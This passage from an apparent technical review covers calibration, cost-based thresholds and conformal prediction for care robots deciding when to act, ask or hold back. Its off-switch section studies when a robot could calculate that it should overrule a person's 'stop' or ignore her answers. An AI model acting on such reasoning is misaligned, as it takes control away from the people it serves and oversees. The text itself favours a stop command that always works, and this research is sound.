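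Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are more than two possible answers. In their tests on photographs, though, it improved ECE and left the trade-off almost unchanged. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same in language models that screen content, where a single temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not help identify the mistakes.

Ensembles can improve the ranking. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If the networks disagree about a case, the average is less confident, so the case ranks lower. Rabanser and Papernot got their largest improvement from ensembles of five networks, which require five times the training and five times the computing for every prediction. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove that the data support the prediction, because Young shows that networks trained in the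 same way can agree almost completely on a question that can't be answered from their data.

### A test on kitchen recordings

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) applied these repairs in *When to Act* to the kind of decision a care robot has to make. They are developing iAssistADL, a device meant to suppress the involuntary movements of people with tremor or ataxia (poor coordination caused by neurological disease) without affecting intended ones. It has to recognise that the person is about to reach, grasp, pour or cut before it helps.

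The researchers used existing recordings of 32 people in kitchens, made with a head-mounted camera and eye tracker. A small neural network used two seconds of data to predict an action that would begin half a second later. The 21 possible labels were 20 common verbs and an "other" category for rare ones. The network's inputs were the direction of gaze, the position and speed of the hands, and a rough summary of the colours in view. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained the network on 24 people, used four others to fit the corrections, and tested it on the remaining four.

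The network's top prediction was right 40% of the time, and its top five included the right action 70% of the time. A different kind of network did about as well. Gaus and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is ambiguity in what people are about to do, but that is only part of the answer because both networks received the same sparse inputs. A colour summary can't distinguish a knife from a spoon, and richer images might remove some of the apparent ambiguity.

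Calibration improved dramatically:

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 0.403 | 2.73 | 0.964 |
| Temperature scaling | 40.2% | 0.071 | 2.22 | 0.785 |
| Platt scaling | 40.4% | 0.085 | 2.06 | 0.753 |
| Isotonic regression, top answer only | 39.9% | 0.039 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

A network would have an ECE of 0.403 if it averaged about 80% confidence but was right 40% of the time. The Brier score in this table adds up the squared errors for all 21 labels, so it can reach 2. Giving every label an equal probability of 1 in 21, which amounts to making no prediction, would score 0.952, slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities. Platt scaling had a higher ECE than temperature scaling but better log loss and Brier scores, so which correction is best depends on the measure.

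The researchers ruled out ensembles as too slow for the device, but their own timings suggest one might be fast enough. One prediction takes 2 to 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so five networks would need 10 to 15 milliseconds of the 40-millisecond control cycle, plus the time to process the camera images once. An ensemble may be worth testing, since it could improve the ranking as well as the numbers.

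### From confidence to action

Gaus and colleagues then used the confidence to control a simple gate. If the top answer's confidence reaches a threshold, the device acts. Otherwise it holds, following the person's movement without adding force. To keep the device from switching rapidly between acting and holding, the gate turns on at one threshold and off at a lower one, and ignores any change for a short time after each switch.

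They simulated the gate by replaying predictions from the recordings, correcting the probabilities with temperature scaling and smoothing them over time. At a threshold of 0.5, act-only precision (the share of correct predictions among those the device acts on) was 0.62 without calibration and 0.80 with it.

Precision rose from 0.62 to 0.80, a relative improvement of 29%. The paper's figure of 47% matches the relative fall in the error rate, from 38% of assists to 20%.

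The calibrated gate also had less than half the coverage, so much of the gain came from acting less often. An uncalibrated gate with a much higher threshold might have done nearly as well. Gaus and colleagues say that calibration also raised precision at any given coverage, but the results of Rabanser and Papernot suggest that this part of the gain should be small. The clearer benefit is that calibration makes the threshold usable. Without it, precision hardly changed until the threshold was extremely high, so a therapist could have turned the dial through most of its range with little effect.

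The paper gives two typical settings for the calibrated gate. Applied to 100 moments, they work out roughly as follows:

| Setting | Acts | Right | Wrong | Holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Balanced | 50 | 32 or 33 | 17 or 18 | 50 |
| Conservative | 25 | 20 | 5 | 75 |

Moving from "always act" to the conservative setting prevents 55 wrong assists but also loses about 20 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error harms the person. Gaus and colleagues favour precision because a wrong assist pushes on someone's arm, while a missed one leaves the arm moving as it would have without help.

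### What the threshold guarantees

The paper also derives a lower limit on precision. Call the threshold τ, and look only at the cases in which the device acts. Each has a confidence of at least τ, so their average confidence is at least τ as well. Now let ε be the most by which confidence can exceed accuracy among those cases. Precision can't fall below average confidence by more than ε, and so

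act-only precision ≥ average confidence − ε ≥ τ − ε

With a threshold of 0.8 and an ε of 0.05, at least 75% of assists will be correct.

The arithmetic is sound, but the overall ECE can't be used as ε. Suppose a recogniser gives 900 answers at 30% confidence, of which 270 are right, and 100 answers at 90%, of which 50 are right. The gap is zero for the 900 and 0.40 for the 100, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, about as good as the best result in the kitchen study. An engineer who used 0.04 as ε would expect a threshold of 0.8 to give a precision of at least 0.76, but the device would act on the 100 confident answers and be wrong half the time. The ECE is low because it averages in the 900 well-calibrated answers that the device doesn't act on.

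ECE does set a weaker limit. If the threshold falls on the edge of a bin, the average gap among the cases in which the device acts can't exceed the ECE divided by the coverage. In this example that is 0.04 ÷ 0.1 = 0.40, which equals the true gap. For a device with an ECE of 0.071 that acts a quarter of the time, the gap could be as large as 0.28. A cautious device therefore needs a separate measurement of calibration at high confidence, where it has the fewest examples. Gaus and colleagues define ε correctly, over the cases in which the device acts, but the ECE they report covers all predictions.

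The gate's two thresholds weaken the guarantee further. Once the device starts acting, it continues until confidence drops below the lower threshold, so τ in the formula has to be that value. Confidence could fall below even the lower threshold during the short period when the gate ignores changes.

### From recordings to a moving arm

The precision of 0.80 is probably somewhat too high. For the replay, the researchers used recordings from the same people whose data they had used to fit the temperature and decide when to stop training, rather than from the people they had kept for testing. The effect may be small, because the temperature is a single number and can't be fitted very closely to a few people, but recordings from a new group would give a fairer figure.

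The experiment also had no motor, so the person in the recordings pours the water regardless of the gate's output. A real wearer would feel a wrong push and resist it or hesitate, and the network would then have to interpret movements that its own mistake had caused. The replay also can't show which errors would matter. At the conservative setting, a device that assisted 100 times a day would be wrong about 20 times. As with artificial legs, the wearer might not notice some of those errors, while others could spill a hot drink.

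Losing a sensor could undo the calibration. The paper describes the system as robust to missing inputs, but accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers removed either the hand data or the scene data. They did not report whether the system's confidence also fell. If it stayed high, the device would be overconfident when a sleeve covered the hand or the kitchen was dark.

No patients took part, and the people in the recordings moved smoothly, unlike those the device is for. Gaus and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recalibrating for each patient. But recalibration wouldn't let the network predict that no action is coming, because every two-second window came just before a labelled action and none of the 21 labels meant "no action". An older person at a kitchen table spends much of her time not starting any action. If her hand shakes while it rests beside the cup, the network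 has to classify the shaking as one of the 21 actions, and the test didn't measure how confident it would be.

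## When should the robot act, ask or hold back?

When a well-calibrated robot reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, but someone still has to decide whether 80% is enough to move an arm. In the kitchen test by Gaus and colleagues, that threshold was a setting for people to choose. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can be used to calculate it from the harm each kind of mistake does.

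### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that the woman at the kitchen table wants the arm's help. If the arm acts, it makes a false assist with probability 1 − p. If it holds back, it misses an assist with probability p. The average costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of holding = p × C_missed

Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

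Suppose a false assist spills hot tea and is ten times as bad as a missed one. If we score the harms as 10 and 1, the threshold for acting is 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 0.91. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 100 and 10 give the same threshold. Setting the ratio requires a judgement about what matters to the person being helped, and people differ. The two people who tried the WAFFLE feeding system at home chose opposite extremes of its assertiveness setting.

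Horvitz worked out this method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. He gave a value to each of four outcomes (acting or not, when the user did or didn't want it) and found the probability of the user wanting help at which acting and not acting had the same expected value. C_false and C_missed are differences between those values. C_false is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when the person doesn't want help, and C_missed is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when the person does.

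The formula works only if p matches how often the robot is right. Suppose a robot reports 0.95 but is right 60% of the time. It acts, because 0.95 is above 0.91, and its average loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The average loss from holding back would have been 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so overconfidence makes the loss almost seven times as large. Underconfidence does less damage here. A robot that reports 0.60 but is right 95% of the time holds back, with an average loss of 0.95, when acting would have reduced it to 0.5.

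Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found something similar in software that watches people work and decides whether to offer help. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, 72% of its offers were right and it caught 92% of the occasions for help. With a threshold derived from costs, those figures fell to 60% and 39%. They attributed the drop to uncalibrated probabilities, which can make a threshold derived from costs perform worse than a fixed one.

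PRISM also separates the probability that someone needs help from the probability that she will accept it:

act if P(accept) ≥ C_false ÷ (C_false + P(need) × C_missed)

With penalties of 10 and 1, the robot needs 91% confidence that she will accept help if she certainly needs it, and 95% if there is only a 50% chance that she does. Treating need and acceptance separately suits care, where a person may clearly need steadying but clearly refuse it. When the probability is close to the threshold, PRISM runs a slower, more thorough check before deciding. A robot arm could do the same by taking another second of video.

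### When a question is worth asking

Asking also does some harm, because it interrupts her and delays the help. Suppose this harm is 0.3 on the same scale, whatever the probability, and that her answer is always right. Asking is then better than holding back when p is above 0.30, and better than acting when 10 × (1 − p) is more than 0.3, which means p is below 0.97. So the robot should hold back when p is below 0.30, ask when it is between 0.30 and 0.97, and act when it is above 0.97.

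That is a very wide range for asking, and it depends on her answers being reliable. Now suppose that the answer the robot receives is right only 80% of the time, because she misunderstands or the robot mishears, and that the robot does whatever the answer indicates. The cost of asking becomes

0.3 + 0.2 × p × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − p) × 10 = 2.3 − 1.8p

Asking is now best only between about 0.82 and 0.94.

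| Probability that she wants help | Act | Hold back | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.94 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

At 0.60, where the robot most needs advice, asking carries twice the loss of doing nothing if the answer is unreliable. With these loss values, asking is never the best choice if fewer than about two-thirds of answers are right.

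The robot could treat her answer as evidence instead of obeying it. By Bayes' rule, an 80%-reliable "yes" raises its confidence from 0.60 to 0.86, still below the 0.91 it needs to act. It would be better not to ask, because the robot would do nothing even after a "yes", which would probably annoy her.

### Questions for someone with dementia

The kind of mistake she makes when answering matters as much as how often she makes it. Suppose she says "no" 20% of the time when she wants help, but never says "yes" when she doesn't. Asking is then best when the probability that she wants help is between 0.38 and 0.95, almost the full range again, because a mistaken "no" carries a penalty of 1 and a mistaken "yes" a penalty of 10.

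Some people with dementia may tend to say "yes". In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, a staff member who watched one man being assessed thought he was giving the answers he believed the assessors wanted. Carers interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures* said that a person might understand a question and still not answer it at face value. One carer thought the reason was fear of being moved out of their home. These are impressions of a few people answering questionnaires, not error rates for robots, but they make it unwise to assume that a clear "yes" reflects what the person thinks or wants.

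Repeating the question may not help much. Two independent answers of "yes", each 80% reliable, would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.96 and justify acting. But someone who says "yes" to be agreeable will probably say it again, so the second answer adds almost nothing.

The timing and wording of the robot's questions are easier to improve. In *Co-Designing and Evaluating a Multimodal Digital Application to Enable People With Dementia*, people with dementia who helped design a questionnaire app said their answers could change a lot over any period and they preferred questions about the present moment. Asking someone "Tea?" with the cup in view is better than asking whether they would like more help with drinks. The robot can also check the answer against what the person does next. If they say "yes" but turn away from the cup, the robot should give some weight to that movement.

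### When holding back is not safe

When a device that steadies a shaking hand holds back, it can still follow the user's movement. Failing to assist therefore does little harm, so the threshold for acting can be high.

The same rule gives very different thresholds for other tasks. The costs below are invented, and each row has its own scale.

| Decision | Cost of a false assist | Cost of a missed assist | Act above |
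|---|---|---|---|
| Push on an arm that is holding hot tea | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Begin lifting her out of bed | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Offer a drink in a heatwave | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Call a carer after a possible fall | 1 | 500 | 0.002 |

The harm from a wrong choice also changes during a task. In mid-lift the robot can no longer wait, so it has to carry on to the chair or go back to the bed. Suppose carrying on does 8 units of harm if she wanted to go back, and going back does 2 if she wanted the chair. The robot should then carry on only if it is at least 80% sure that she wants the chair. As it nears the chair, going back becomes riskier and that threshold falls. *Proactive Service Agents (2026)*, a framework for deciding when software should stay silent, ask, assist or act, limits its decision rule to occasions when silence is an acceptable option. An engineer who borrows such a rule for a lifting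 robot has to check that condition throughout the lift.

After a fall, a person's silence can be the most important evidence the robot gets. LookOut treated an unanswered question as a sign that the user was busy. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. That is polite when the user is working at a desk. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (Benali and Caleb-Solly, 2024) describes a robot that speaks to someone who is facing away and gets no reply. The person may be asleep and want to be left alone, or may have lost consciousness. In the paper's video, the robot goes away after a while.

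The fall detector described earlier was right in one of every 770 alarms, or 0.13%. That is below the table's threshold of 0.2%, so the robot asks the woman whether she is all right before calling anyone. If 60% of people who have fallen would not reply, compared with 5% of those who had just sat down, silence raises the probability of a fall to about 1.5%. That is seven times the threshold, so the robot should call. About 36 of her 730 false alarms a year would lead to a needless visit. However, if she had fallen and said "I'm fine" out of embarrassment, nobody would come.

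### How to stop a robot from dithering

Confidence fluctuates from one reading to the next. If the readings are 0.89, 0.92, 0.90, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92, and the threshold is 0.91, the arm switches five times. With readings every 40 milliseconds, the older person would feel this as a judder.

The gate that Gaus and colleagues simulated prevents this by using two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. If the arm starts at 0.91 and stops only below 0.80, it switches on at the second reading and stays on. The drawback is that it keeps helping at, say, 0.82, where it would hold back if it were deciding afresh. That is worthwhile if suddenly withdrawing support does harm of its own. If that harm is 1.2, continuing is better as long as 10 × (1 − p) is less than p + 1.2, which gives a lower threshold of 0.80.

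The gate also had a refractory period, a short time after each switch when it ignores further changes. This stops the judder too, but it also prolongs mistakes. In Huang's powered-knee experiment, some errors became critical at 200 milliseconds, so a refractory period that long could make a harmless false start dangerous. A safer design delays only restarts and lets the robot stop whenever that is safe. A longer delay can work the same way for speech, so that after someone declines tea, the robot waits half an hour before offering it again.

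### Acting in order to find out

The rules so far compare the costs of a single decision. The robot would often do better to plan a few steps ahead, because a low-cost action now can make the next decision easier. Suppose p is 0.60 and the arm can watch her for another second, at a cost of 0.05, to get a reading that is right 95% of the time. Watching and then following that reading costs 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.28. This is slightly better than asking her, even if her answers are perfect, and it doesn't interrupt her.

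The standard mathematical form for such plans is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a list of possible states of the world, such as "she wants tea and the cup is empty", the probability that each action changes one state into another, and a reward for each action in each state. The robot can't observe the state directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and after taking action a and observing o it updates the belief:

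new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

This update is Bayes' rule with an extra step for how the world may have changed. The robot then looks for the course of action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less. Watching, asking and waiting need no special rules, because they are actions that help by improving the robot's belief. Planning this way can take a lot of computing time, since the number of possible futures grows very quickly.

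Saborío and colleagues used a POMDP in their 2025 robot, which helps a worker build one of two kinds of wooden insect hotel. Nobody tells the robot which kind. Some parts are common to both hotels, some belong to only one, and some are missing from the worker's table. Overhead cameras detect the coloured parts, and the robot infers the goal from what the worker has used. The robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for looking and a penalty of 10 for fetching a part without enough information. It receives a reward of 2 for fetching a part that is needed when the conditions are right.

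With those numbers, the robot tended to look several times, bring a common part that would be useful either way, and leave the specific parts until it was surer. When all the specific parts were missing, looking couldn't reveal the type of hotel. The robot then brought one specific part, partly to learn what the worker intended. If the worker didn't use it, the robot brought the other kind.

In one simulated scenario, the robot completed all 20 runs. The runs took 344 seconds on average, and the robot's caution kept the worker waiting for parts for 227 of those. When the worker was slow or inactive, the robot brought the missing parts itself. In a care home, a robot that did this could keep putting things in front of a woman who has stopped because she is tired.

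This kind of experiment is reasonable with a cup, because the arm can slide it a few centimetres closer and little is lost if she ignores it. Bringing her the wrong pills to see whether she takes them is unreasonable, because the robot would learn of its mistake only by harming her.

### The off-switch game

A robot that weighs the consequences of its actions might also weigh whether to obey. If an older woman says "stop" and the robot is 95% sure that she wants help, should it treat the word as a mistake? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a model of one robot and one person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It tries to do what is best for her, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

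As before, wanted help has a value of +1, unwanted help −10 and no help 0. If the probability p that the person wants help is 0.95, acting has an average value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If the robot lets her decide and she chooses correctly, she accepts help in the 95% of cases where it is worth +1 and refuses it in the rest, for an average of 0.95. Deferring is therefore better, even though the robot was already confident enough to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses what is better for her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

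The result depends on her choices carrying information. For a person who sometimes errs, and a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices match what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if somebody pressed the off switch at random. A robot that is certain has σ² = 0, so it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

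The paper argues that a toddler alone in a self-driving car shouldn't have a big red off switch, because the toddler's choices carry little information. It adds that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A woman with a tremor knows whether she wants tea, even if the robot has trouble reading her hand movements. Dementia is harder to classify, because a woman with dementia may be unable to judge whether the brakes on her walker are on, yet still be the only authority on whether her shoulder hurts.

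### Why the robot might still overrule her

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that even a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the reason to defer. In his example, software estimates a 90% chance that its user will like a hotel. The likely benefit of booking is large and the possible harm is small, so if the software estimates that more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are wrong, it does better to book without asking.

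Deferring is often less fragile than that in care, because a wrong action does more harm. In the tea example, deferring remains better until about 34% of answers are wrong. But if the robot is overconfident and puts p at 0.99, the limit drops to about 9%. The small speech recognisers tested on people with dementia got about a third of words wrong. A robot that knew this but was overconfident in its own reading would calculate that it should ignore her answer. Neth argues more broadly that the guarantee depends on the robot having a sensible prior, even though the off switch was supposed to protect against bad ones.

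A robot may also know something that the older person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can then be best not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. Always asking scores 1 on average, while asking only about the code that could crash her computer, and running the other code at once, scores 1.75. That result is easy to accept for files, but in a bathroom the robot might detect a wet floor that the older person hasn't noticed, and the same mathematics could justify blocking her way.

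*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds that a robot with a perfect model of a fallible person does better by sometimes disobeying her. With a flawed model, it can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. The dangerous flaw is leaving out something she cares about. If the model covers hunger and thirst but not pain, the robot can't explain why she would refuse a drink she seems to want, so her refusal looks like an error. Including too many possible concerns is a safer mistake, because it made the simulated robots more obedient. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience.

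Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, concludes from similar failures that one small, verified module should make the robot obey a stop command, so that obedience doesn't depend on its whole model of human values being right. *Proactive Service Agents* likewise argues that an agent shouldn't treat a lack of authorisation as just a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. For a care robot, this seems the right answer to Neth. The off-switch game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into the robot, but it is a poor substitute for a stop button that works whatever the robot calculates. During a lift, "stop" has to mean taking the person to the nearest safe support.

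### How many questions will people put up with?

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, measured how much effort it takes to answer a robot's questions. Their feeding robot can ask the user how to pick up an unfamiliar piece of food. In an online study, people answered such questions every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video, and rated the effort on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the group made up of 14 people with mobility limitations and three therapists simulating one, and 0.36 for the 89 other participants.

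The robot asks only when its doubt about the best way to pick up the food outweighs the predicted effort of answering. In simulation, it asked about roughly 87% of foods when its estimate of effort came from people without limitations. When the estimate came from therapists and people with limitations, it asked about roughly 33%, and its success rate at picking up food fell from 0.67 to 0.34. A robot that asks disabled users fewer questions to spare them effort may therefore serve them worse.

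Nineteen people then tried the real robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and difficult to spear. Its success was 26% higher than that of a version that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than a version that always asked. Eighteen of the 19 were aged 19 to 31 and had no limitations. The other, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, found all the versions easy, perhaps because asking for and directing help was already part of daily life. Each version served only six pieces of food, so the study can't show how people would feel about the questions after a month of meals.

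People may be less patient with a robot they use for longer. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care (2026)*, a review, lists frequent interruptions among the failures in conversations between a robot and older Swedish adults. It also describes field trials in which the robot gave a stock reply to many remarks because it had no confident answer. A designer can cap the number of questions per day, but the cap should not apply to "Are you all right?" after a possible fall. Robots can also ask only when the prediction set contains more than one intention.

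### Robots that sound sure

Asking helps only if the person feels free to disagree. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a home health robot says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one.

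People who saw the robot explain itself with details from its records were less likely to blame the user's memory (22%, against 50% without the explanation) and more likely to suspect that someone else had changed the schedule. But the explanation made no significant difference to which time they chose. Many followed the robot even though they suspected a fault or interference.

The participants were 41 years old on average and were judging a fictional user's memory, not their own. An older woman who already doubts her memory might give way to the robot more easily, or she might trust a routine she has kept for years. No version of the robot expressed doubt, so the experiment can't show whether saying "I'm not certain" would have helped.

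Over-trust also makes a person's answers less informative. If the robot says, "It's time for your pills, shall I bring them?", a woman who trusts it too much may say "yes" only because it sounded confident. Suppose she says "yes" 95% of the time when she wants the pills and two-thirds of the time when she doesn't. If the robot was 60% confident that she wanted them, her "yes" should raise its confidence to only 68%. A robot that assumes her answers are reliable would become almost certain. Asking "Tea or pills?" would make her answer more informative because it does less to suggest one.

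## What can conformal prediction guarantee about a person's intention?

Conformal prediction can help a robot choose which intentions to name when it asks a question such as "Tea or pills?" The woman's answer won't help much if the robot leaves out what she wants, but listing everything she could want makes no use of what it has observed. The method uses held-out examples to build a prediction set, a list of possible intentions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed it, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates it to the late 1990s. It suits robots because the guarantee holds even when the recogniser's confidence is badly calibrated.

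### From 99 examples to a shortlist

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard version. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 reaches across a kitchen table, know what the person wanted each time, and kept these recordings out of the training data. They first give each reach a score:

score = 1 − probability the recogniser gave to the true intention

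If the recogniser gave the truth 0.9, the score is 0.1. If it gave the truth only 0.1, the score is 0.9, so high scores mark the worst mistakes. The engineers then sort the scores and look for a cut-off. For a 5% error target, its position in the order is

(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. (If the result isn't a whole number, they round up.) Say that this score is 0.80. On a new reach, the robot keeps every intention that would score 0.80 or less, which means every intention with a probability of at least 0.20. Here is the result for the woman with the tremor, using the probabilities from the Bayesian example:

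| Evidence so far | Drink | Pill box | Push away | Prediction set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand path | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 | Drink, pill box | Asks "Tea or pills?" |
| Hand path and gaze | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 | Drink | Slides the cup closer |

If the new reach is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. The 95th score is therefore the right cut-off, because the new score has a 95% chance of falling at or below it. Whenever it does, the true intention is on the list. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) gives the general rule that a new score falls at or below the k-th smallest of n scores with probability k ÷ (n + 1).

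This argument doesn't depend on how good the recogniser is. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The main assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means the old cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent recordings of the same people in the same conditions meet this assumption, but ninety-nine reaches at breakfast and one late in the evening, when the woman is tired, probably don't.

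A bad recogniser makes the lists longer. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores produce valid lists, but those lists are useless because they contain a random selection of answers. Better scores shorten the lists without weakening the guarantee. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute the scores, which made the lists 4.7–9.9% shorter on image classification tasks (*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*).

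The method also needs at least 19 examples to rule out any intention at a 5% target error rate. With 18, the formula calls for the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every intention.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is the coverage, or how often the prediction set contains the truth. It is an average over all people and occasions, so coverage can be lower for a particular person. It is also an average over every collection of calibration examples the engineers might have gathered. With 99 examples, about one collection in 100 would give coverage below 89%.

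Nor is 95% the chance that the robot is right when it acts without asking. Suppose that on 100 occasions the list has one entry 20 times and several entries 80 times, and that it misses the truth five times. If all five misses are among the 20 single-entry lists, the robot is wrong in a quarter of the cases in which it acts. The limit is

share of unasked actions that are wrong ≤ error target ÷ share of occasions on which the robot acts unasked

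*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) shows how large this effect can be when predicting preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so every miss came from the other 27.3%. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of the definite predictions were wrong. A developer who reports only that a care robot's sets reach 90% coverage could be hiding equally poor act-only precision.

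### Asking when the list has more than one entry

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of using the list to trigger requests for help. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software uses conformal prediction to select which ones to keep. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if several remain.

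The fifth option lets the robot allow for an unlisted intention, such as the dizzy woman's reach for the table edge, and ask about it. This is reliable only if the calibration examples include such intentions.

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. If each of five decisions had an independent 95% chance of being right, all five would be right only 77% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. A calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and tightened the cut-off until 99 in 100 sets of that size would meet the target.

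KnowNo was tested on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on an arm that sorted toy food. The comparison method, which uses no calibration, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Uncalibrated list | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
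| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |
| Sorting, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Uncalibrated list | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |

Across all experiments, robots using KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than those using the alternatives. The kitchen robot chose the right plan more often than the target required but finished only 76% of tasks. This is because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm can carry it out, so a care robot could choose the right cup for an older person and still drop it.

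A bigger worry is the number of questions the robot asks, which the guarantee doesn't limit. In the sorting test, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, although each trial involved only three items. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time. Newer models should need to ask less often, but no model can tell which bowl someone means if the instruction and the scene don't reveal it.

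### Asking only when the answer would change the action

A robot that is unsure what a person wants doesn't always need to ask. The woman may want to drink the tea or just warm her hands on the cup, but the arm should slide the cup closer in either case. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) built this idea into a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning, described in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*. The robot lists the likely intentions, works out the best action for each, and asks only if the actions differ. If no intention passes the cut-off, it stops.

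The method can also limit several risks at once, such as the share of wrong actions and how often the robot asks a question. Engineers try thousands of settings on 400 calibration cases. Each setting combines a cut-off with a temperature, a number that softens or sharpens the recogniser's probabilities. They keep a setting only if its results would be very unlikely if the true risk were above the limit. Sometimes no setting passes because the recogniser isn't good enough to keep both mistakes and questions within their limits. The engineers find this out before anyone uses the robot, and must then relax a limit or improve the recogniser.

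In a task with several steps, a wrong action can put the robot in a situation that the calibration cases didn't cover. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the limit on wrong actions to the limit on questions. If engineers set 15% for wrong actions and 30% for questions, the guaranteed limit on questions rises to 45%.

They ran four experiments, the first two in simulation and the others with robot arms:

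| Experiment | Success, new method | Asked for help | Success, KnowNo | Asked for help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars choosing between five narrow hallways | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| A robot working around a person in a house | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting objects into a person's categories | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Two arms taking an object and choosing a bin | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

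Success here means choosing the right action. In the last experiment, the new method completed the task in 67% of the 30 cases tested on the real arms.

The zero in the second row is hard to explain, because a robot that never asks for help should do about as well as the version without help, which succeeded 61% of the time. Lidard and colleagues put the reduction in help at 5–30% in their introduction and at 8–87% in their conclusion. The lower range is safer to quote because it roughly fits the differences in percentage points in the other three experiments. The reduction was largest in the hallways, where the person was simulated and had only five possible intentions. With the real arms, the robot still asked in more than four cases out of five.

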